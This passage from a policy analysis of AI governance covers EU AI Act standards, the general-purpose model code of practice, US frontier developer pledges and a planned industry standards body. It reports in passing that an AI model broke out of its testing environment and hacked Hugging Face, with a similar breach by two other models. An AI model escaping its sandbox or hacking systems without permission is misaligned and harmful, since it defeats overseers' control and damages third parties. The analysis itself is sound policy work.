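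Some newer bills would require more of developers in return for legal protection. Fryc describes proposals in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would shield AI developers from certain product liability claims if they test and audit their systems. Developers would also have to send the state attorney general a data sheet covering the training data, the risks they foresaw and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, so officials would have this evidence before anyone was hurt. But the bills would measure all this against "industry best practices", which again leaves unclear what counts as good enough. Firms that only deploy AI would face lighter requirements, mainly having a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

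When Ohio's act was new, *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, a discussion of the act, raised the question of whether safe harbours change behaviour. Statements from the Texas bill's supporters don't answer it, because they were predictions made before the law took effect. A rise in the number of Ohio firms with security programmes wouldn't show that the act was responsible, because insurers and customers have also become more demanding since 2018. Researchers would need to compare Ohio with similar states that had no such law, both before and after the act passed.

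Texas offers a better test because firms with 240 employees can claim the protection and firms with 260 can't, although they should be otherwise similar. If the law works, firms just below the limit should have begun to adopt recognised frameworks more often than those just above it, and in time should have fewer breaches. Similar comparisons at the thresholds of 20 and 100 employees would show whether small firms do more when the law requires more of them or give up on the defence.

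## The European Union's AI standards and code of practice

The European Union commissions new AI standards, while American state laws that mention such standards refer to existing ones. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad duties and leaves much of the detail to voluntary standards for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards ran more than a year late.

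### From legal duty to technical standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards bodies. For example, a law can require that toys not choke small children, while a standard gives the size of the test cylinder that a loose part must not fit inside.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by sending a request to a standards body. A standard written in response is called a harmonised standard. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that then follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, but only with the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard on record-keeping, for example, creates no presumption that the firm's system is accurate.

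A firm can comply without following the standard, but it must then persuade a regulator that its method satisfies a phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy". Small companies, unlike large ones, usually can't pay lawyers and engineers to make that argument. This helps explain why *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which is based on interviews with 23 organisations developing AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

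The Act itself adds pressure to apply the harmonised standards to some products. A company that sells a system for identifying people by their faces may assess its own product if it has applied the standards in full. Otherwise it must hire an outside assessor.

In 2016, in a dispute over stone supplied for a building in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the Commission had to disclose several of these standards, mostly on toys, to campaigners who had asked for free access.

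### The standards for high-risk AI

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. The main standards cover these subjects:

| Subject | Number | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 18228 | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
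| Data quality | 18284 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data |
| Bias | 18283 | Look for biases in the data and correct them |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 18229-1 | Keep logs, give clear instructions and let a person stop the system |
| Accuracy and robustness | 18229-2 | Perform consistently and cope with errors |
| Cybersecurity | 18282 | Resist tampering, including with training data |
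| Quality management | 18286 | Document how the company designs, tests and monitors its systems |
| Conformity assessment | 18285 | Check the system before sale |

The committee missed its first deadline of 30 April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted "an exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts.

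The quality management standard, EN 18286, came first. The committee sent out a draft for comment in October 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its legal status as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include delays to the supporting standards, which had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected",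 and slow preparations by national authorities.

In theory, firms could have met the original deadline without any standards. Lawmakers' decision to postpone it is good evidence that firms needed these voluntary standards in practice. It also shows a drawback of the European method, since a private committee that misses its deadline can delay a law.

### Why the committee took so long

In an online newsletter, Smith blames the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, as well as the novelty of the work. The AI committee had to write requirements in areas with "no existing state of the art", whereas a standard for electrical wire records what engineers already know. For instance, there is no agreed test of whether a tired employee supervising an AI system would notice its mistakes.

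The committee also could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission judged unsuitable because its concept of risk differs from the Act's.

Some of the disagreements were not technical. In September 2025, the EU's ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, began an inquiry into the standards. *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, published by the European Ombudsman, noted that the committee also had to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. One such choice is how large a gap between women and men is acceptable for the hiring tool. NIST left that limit open, and it's not obvious why a standards committee should set it.

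The Commission tried to prevent vague wording, which committees can often agree on when they can't agree on a number. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist that required reproducible tests and wording that left no room for arbitrary choices. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Fixing these took time, but a vague standard would have given firms a presumption of conformity while requiring very little of them.

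The checklist also favours requirements on the design and properties of a product over requirements on the company that makes it. Yet the quality management standard, which mainly concerns the company, was ready first, partly because the Act itself requires a quality management system. Elsewhere in AI, too, agreement on process has come sooner than agreement on performance. The standards on accuracy and bias will be a better test of whether the European method can produce a pass mark.

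The law firm CMS reports that the October 2025 measures to speed up the work reduced the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned of harm to consensus and "serious unintended consequences". If the standards prove inadequate, the Commission could write the rules itself as "common specifications". In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

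### Do large companies dominate?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. That July it complained to the ombudswoman that a few large companies dominated the work, and that the Commission had failed to make the process open and balanced.

In reply, the European Commission cited a survey that appears to show the opposite. A task group within the committee sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the answers showed that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

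Both claims could be true, because the independents may include consultants. A committee of 100 might have 40 company employees, 20 consultants, and 40 academics, officials and campaigners. Companies and consultancies would supply 60 members by the campaigners' method. If the consultants called themselves independent, 60 members would also count as outside industry in the survey. A consultant's independence depends on who the clients are, which members don't have to disclose. The Commission also gave no response rate for the survey.

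A headcount is a poor measure of influence because a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while an academic may manage only a few. Tracing changes between drafts to the people who proposed them would be more useful, but outsiders can't do this because CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential. Their online platform lists each expert's national standards body but not their employer, and a code of conduct restricts members from revealing one another's affiliations.

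CEN and CENELEC's reply, attached to the Commission's, addressed openness rather than dominance. It listed a public website, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and a period when anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body. These measures help people follow the work but don't show who shaped it.

The Commission reasonably argued that industry should have a central role because it has the expertise and will be the main user of the standards. It also rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, since those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. But the campaigners had also asked for experts' employers and consultants' clients to be made public, which would exclude nobody. The Commission answered mainly that it didn't hold this information and that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business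 model would need study. Their members sell standards, so free drafts might reduce sales, but it is hard to see how a list of employers would.

The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but she asked for more openness, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported two days later. It is legally unsettled whether the public has a right to minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, points out that the Court's 2024 ruling covered finished standards and left that question open.

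The association Small Business Standards represents small firms on the committee and leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives it an average of €1.65 million a year, which has to cover all its work, not only AI. Consumer, environmental and trade union bodies also take part with EU funding. According to the Commission, their main difficulties include how long the work takes and the cost of attending.

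### A code for general-purpose models

Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models to the Act at a late stage, and developers of those models needed something to follow before standards existed. The Commission therefore arranged a code of practice. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and campaigners. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The code came out on 10 July 2025, two months late but less than a year after work began. The chairs could decide after hearing objections, whereas JTC 21 had to find a consensus.

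Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the code's three chapters. The transparency chapter commits developers to documenting each model and how they trained it. The copyright chapter commits them to respecting paywalls and machine-readable requests not to copy a website. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

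A developer that signs the safety chapter must first write a framework explaining how it will assess and control risks. For each model, it then lists the possible dangers, works out how they could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be. It must always consider four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
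- offensive hacking
- large-scale manipulation of people

The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict its use, or withdraw it.

The developer sends the evidence to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, in a report due by the time the model goes on sale. In the report, the developer must explain why it thinks the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It must also include any reports from outside evaluators, or justify not using one, and provide five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see some of what the model did. If a model gave dangerous answers 2 per cent of the time, five random samples would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time, but the AI Office can ask for more.

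After release, developers must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

The code comes closer to setting a pass mark than most AI standards do, but each developer still sets its own. Each developer must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. As in California, two developers could comply with different limits, but each must justify its limits to the AI Office.

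Parts of the code also needed explaining after developers had begun to use it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, includes a detailed checklist for just one measure, which sets out who inside a company should oversee, manage, monitor and independently check systemic risks.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

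By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which requires much less of its signatories, had over 180 of them by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

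A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act. Developers have had legal duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and they have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

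Signing the code simplifies a developer's relationship with the regulator. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, and that it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not bring a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. Developers that do not sign must explain how their own methods satisfy the Act and can expect more requests for information. Meta can therefore comply without the code but has more to explain, as does xAI on transparency and copyright.

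It is too early to say whether the code has made models safer, since enforcement began only four months ago. Signatories' safety frameworks are weak evidence of its effect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published frameworks before the code existed. A better test would compare how quickly signatories and Meta adopted practices that were new in the code, such as measurable risk levels for manipulation. The AI Office will also be able to compare incident reports, although a company may report more incidents because it looks harder for them.

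*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the discretion left to developers, together with industry's part in writing the standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents. It also observes that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for agents that plan and use new tools. The code partly addresses this problem by requiring a new assessment when a model's capabilities or uses change materially, but it relies on the developer to notice the change.

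### What small firms have to do

The safety chapter doesn't apply to most small firms because it covers only models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation, and a developer can argue that its model should not be classified as a systemic risk.

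This threshold applies to the model, whatever the size of the company, so a small developer can cross it. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A laboratory with 20 employees and enough funding could afford that, and would then have broadly the same safety duties as Google.

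The code allows such a firm to write less detailed reports, ask the AI Office for help with monitoring, and have one board member oversee risk instead of a committee. These allowances don't raise the amount of risk the firm may accept, and it still has to test the model, justify the remaining risk and make a member of its executive team responsible for monitoring.

The threshold is less effective against small firms that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm generally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of that. A two-person firm could therefore make a freely downloadable model more dangerous and stay outside the code.

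A small firm that builds ordinary products has more to gain from the transparency chapter. If it uses a signatory's model, it can ask for documentation and should normally receive it within 14 days. Under the Act, hiring tools are high-risk whatever the size of the seller, so the five-person company with the hiring tool would need its own risk assessment and could use those documents in it. The full set of high-risk duties will apply to the company from December 2027.

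The Act reduces the burden on such a company. It allows small firms to provide simpler documentation, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Outside assessors must also consider a firm's size when they set their fees, but this makes little difference to most sellers of hiring tools, which may assess themselves.

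The limit on fines matters more. For breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A small firm's maximum is the lower of the two, so a company with revenue of €500,000 would pay at most €15,000. That protects it from ruin, but if proper testing cost €50,000, the fine alone would not make the testing worthwhile. The incentive would have to come from the regulator's power to take the product off the market.

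## Frontier AI developers' joint commitments and planned standards body

The United States has no federal law on frontier models comparable to the EU's AI Act. The largest developers have instead made voluntary promises since 2023, and three of them now plan to set up their own standards body. The promises have become more specific, but a company that breaks one still faces no penalty under the agreements.

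### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company whose models remained less powerful than the leading ones had promised very little. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

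At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each would state what level of severe risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 12 companies that had published such a policy, leaving eight signatories without one.

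### Did companies keep the White House pledges?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. The pledges didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators:

| Commitment | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Outsiders test the company's models |
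| Information sharing | 4 | The company shares information with government |
| Security of model weights | 3 | It has a programme to detect insider threats |
| Outside reports of flaws | 2 | Its rewards for finding bugs cover AI systems |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | It watermarks images or records their origin |
| Public reporting | 7 | It reports its safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | It takes steps to protect children |
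| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | It supports AI training for students and workers |

A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and anything that appeared after 31 December 2024 did not count.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent (4 points). The top six companies, each with at least 60 per cent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

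Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. Meta was one of the 11 but still scored at least 60 per cent overall, because security accounted for only three of the 30 points. Public reporting accounted for seven, and a different weighting would have changed the ranking.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reason to keep their defences against theft secret. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

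It is also unclear whether the pledges changed anything. The researchers searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, several months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. They also had no comparison group of companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, assign duties according to each company's role, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

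### Similar frameworks, different thresholds

Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House pledges. The Frontier Model Forum traces them to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR published an introduction to the idea. The frameworks METR studied share a structure. A developer tests its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. If the results are dangerous, it tightens security and limits how people can use the model. It also commits to some form of accountability, so that somebody checks whether it followed the policy.

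The Forum's technical reports describe what its members do and encourage them to use similar methods, but they do not set requirements that a member could fail to meet. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), members still needed better ways to model threats, standard methods for testing capabilities, and evidence that their safeguards worked. They also had to decide how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits, which the Forum thought required a wide public discussion.

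Developers' frameworks used different terms in 2025. Anthropic's had "AI Safety Levels", Google DeepMind's had "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI's classed dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". The thresholds behind these labels also differed, partly because developers compared their models with different baselines. OpenAI asked how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, which depends on what else is available when the model is released. The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question.

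Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with 2021 tools, 25 per cent with a rival's public model, and 30 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools but only 5 compared with the rival's model. Two developers could therefore get the same result on the same test and disagree about whether they had crossed a threshold. If each new model is compared only with the last one, a series of small increases could also add up to a large one without triggering a safeguard.

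Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests the approaching laws achieved at least some of what the pledges had not. The institute still judged the frameworks to have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

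Two projects could make these practices more uniform. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a formal standard on the risks of frontier AI. INCITS, an American standards committee accredited by ANSI, is running the project with support from the Frontier Model Forum. The project is the closest the field has come to a voluntary consensus standard for frontier developers, but if it takes as long as a typical ISO standard, it won't be ready until about 2029.

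The other project is the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will turn existing standards and frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. Appia plans to cover the whole AI supply chain, so a small firm that builds on another company's model might be able to reuse evidence its supplier has gathered.

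### A voluntary framework that nobody could read

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the order a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. It encouraged developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models, but expressly ruled out a licensing or preclearance system.

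Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to qualify. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and help choose those partners.

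In early July, officials and companies were negotiating broader standards for releasing models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could have access to advanced models in the United States and abroad.

Two incidents that summer made the talks more urgent. An OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A few days later, Anthropic reported a similar breach involving two of its models. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met White House officials on 4 August.

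According to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), companies would be expected to provide access at least 30 days before public release, though reportedly only for models with the most advanced hacking abilities. In the order, 30 days was the maximum, and the period ended with the release to trusted partners. Outsiders couldn't tell which description was right, because the White House had no plan at the time to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

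Secrecy also prevents such a framework from becoming a baseline. A small developer can't follow rules it hasn't seen, an insurer can't make them a condition of cover, and a court can't use them to decide what a careful company would have done. There may be good reasons to keep details of hacking tests secret, but they don't apply to the deadlines or to which models the framework covers.

### The renamed federal centre

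A small centre at NIST tests advanced models for the government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. NIST has called it CAISSI since the September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence".

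According to EY, on 5 May 2026 the government announced voluntary agreements with several developers that give the centre access to some models before release. OpenAI says testing by the American centre and its British counterpart led to concrete improvements to its systems. CAISSI is also drafting guidance on how to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives its user, and will take comments until 22 February 2027. If developers adopted a common method from that guidance, their test results would be easier to compare.

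The centre's leadership has been less stable. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick in August that it had no permanent head. The AI researcher Collin Burns had lost the job in April after four days, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer. Companies may hesitate to give the centre their unreleased models if they think its decisions depend on political favour.

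### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point agreement after their leaders met Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the main undertakings:

- Companies will adopt internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended.
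- They will give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking or entering systems without permission.
- Outside parties will assess the companies.
- An independent committee of each company's board will review internal progress reports on the controls.

The agreement focuses on hacking in direct response to the summer's incidents, and the board committee is more specific than anything in the 2023 pledges. But the agreement doesn't settle how dangerous a model may be before a company must hold it back. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six signatories.

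The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoing. Duball notes that he did not name the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, including by breaking published promises, and its cases helped enforce the payment card standard. State law may provide some enforcement instead, since California can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. If a signatory copied the joint promises into that framework, they would become enforceable.

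Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement "a start". Little is publicly known about what the six companies have done under it since. Useful evidence would include the auditors' names, what they were allowed to examine, and a summary of their findings. Wang and colleagues had recommended such public reporting a year earlier, after finding that nobody had a way to monitor the 2023 pledges.

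### How FINRA works

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want a new body to supply the auditors and rules that the audits will need. They would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, and that its members' fees pay for this.

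FINRA's power comes from federal law. A brokerage firm that deals with the public must generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, and join FINRA. Firms could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead until Congress removed that option in 1983. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm can no longer do most kinds of brokerage business.

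The SEC supervises FINRA. It must approve most new FINRA rules, can change existing ones, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. FERC has similarly overseen NERC's electricity standards since 2007.

FINRA also shows how one body can cover firms of very different sizes. It has roughly 3,000 members, most of them small. Fees rise with revenue, and small firms elect some board members. How much capital a brokerage must hold depends mainly on its activities. Under SEC rules, a firm that holds customers' money and shares generally needs at least $250,000, even if it has only two people, while one that never handles them may need only $5,000.

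Compulsory membership and federal supervision don't guarantee good results. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and, before that, to its predecessor. Both organizations and the SEC failed to uncover his fraud before he confessed in 2008.

### The plan for an AI version

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy), developers would submit new models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved itself. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the body to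 be able to slow the industry down if necessary.

The White House considered a similar plan, which officials had developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

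Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that this is the tentative name, and that the companies had considered several well-known people as chief executive. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The plan as reported in September lacks the main sources of FINRA's power:

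| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | Voluntary, then a condition of US release | No legal duty to join |
| Government oversight | SEC | The three companies wanted federal oversight | None |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release | Not set out |
| Funding | Member fees | Mostly industry | Not set out |

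Expulsion from the AI body would do little damage unless customers, insurers, cloud providers or governments refused to deal with developers outside it. The sponsors could create some of that pressure themselves. Google, for example, could require cloud customers that train large models on its chips to join. But that would make Google a gatekeeper for its competitors.

### Guardrails or a cartel?

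Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes a blog post from 13 September in which Gomez agreed that AI needed guardrails. Gomez wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them", who takes part, and whose interests they protect.

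Cohere has a commercial interest in the answer, but the concern is still serious. As with other standards, the fixed cost of preparing for a review would burden smaller developers more. The sponsors could also write tests that suit their own products. For instance, a test could assume that a developer can monitor every user, which is impossible for a company that lets people download its models.

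Opposition to the standards body extends beyond smaller rivals. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Meta signed the Joint Commitment about two weeks later, so it was apparently willing to accept some form of outside assessment.

American antitrust law generally allows competitors to agree on safety standards, but is much less likely to let them use those standards to exclude a rival or hold back products. Two cases involving the New York Stock Exchange show why federal oversight matters. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the exchange had violated antitrust law by ordering its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him reasons or a hearing. The Court noted that the SEC had no power to review such decisions. In 1975 it rejected an antitrust challenge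 to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them.

Without a federal supervisor, the AI body's position would be closer to the exchange's in 1963. If it refused to certify a competitor's model, the competitor could sue, and the court would probably look closely at whether the body had given it a fair hearing. The federal statute that limits the liability of standards developers would help only partly, because it requires open and balanced procedures and protects the organisation but not the companies that take part.

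The legal risk also depends on what the companies agree to do. A published test that every developer can take on the same terms is fairly easy to defend. An agreement among the three leading companies on when each may release its next model looks much more like a restriction on output, even if they believe a slower pace would be safer.

The sponsors argue for industry control on the grounds of expertise and cost. Hassabis wrote that the body would need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to attract excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. This need is a good reason for large companies to pay, but Gomez's question about who should write the rules remains open.

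Nguyen and colleagues suggest that money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. Independent institutions would carry out the tests, and companies would commit to several years of funding and model access together, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This would address much of the cartel objection, but it needs a funder outside the industry, and the evaluators would still depend on companies for access unless a law guaranteed it.

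### Self-regulation or statute

Some commentators prefer private standards to a federal agency. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the agreement as in many ways a positive step but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing because a regulator controlled by the White House would be the wrong tool. The turnover at the federal centre lends this argument some support, but a body that three AI companies create and fund isn't independent merely because the White House doesn't control it.

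Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to act. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that companies that might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write them. It also says developers have backslid on their safety commitments over the past year. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, and recommends that it reverse changes it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

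ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator set minimum standards using evidence from industry, government and independent researchers. In an emergency, the government could go beyond these standards, subject to prompt court review. The standards could never be lowered, which would prevent backsliding but could also preserve a costly test after researchers had found that it measured nothing useful, unless the law allowed the regulator to replace it with a better one.

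Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would add legal liability, so that developers pay for the harm they cause. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. The claimants argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. Such cases could give a private standard force if courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care, though a decision may take years.

The sponsors don't oppose all federal law. They first wanted government oversight for their standards body, and OpenAI has called for a lasting national framework and a stronger federal centre. But when the six companies signed the Joint Commitment, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress had not agreed on a bill. If Congress later agrees on one, it could give the companies' body legal powers, as it did for NERC after almost four decades of voluntary rules. That would be easier to justify if smaller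 developers and the public had already helped write the standards.

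## What separates effective baselines from weak ones

Some voluntary standards have changed what firms do, while others have mostly produced certificates and reports. This table compares eleven cases on the features most likely to explain the difference.

| Case | Who wrote it | How specific | Who checks | What failure can cost | Small firms | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | Council founded by card brands | Detailed controls | Assessors, scanners or the firm | Charges through the bank; loss of card payments | Same rules, lighter proof | Fair on compliance, weak on breaches |
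| Cyber Essentials | British government | Five controls | Assessor marks a form; tests for Plus | Some contracts | Same rules, lower fee | Good on adoption, weak on attacks |
| Connected devices | British government, then ETSI | Three simple duties in law | Manufacturer and regulator | Fines | Same rules | Good on slow voluntary uptake, little on the law |
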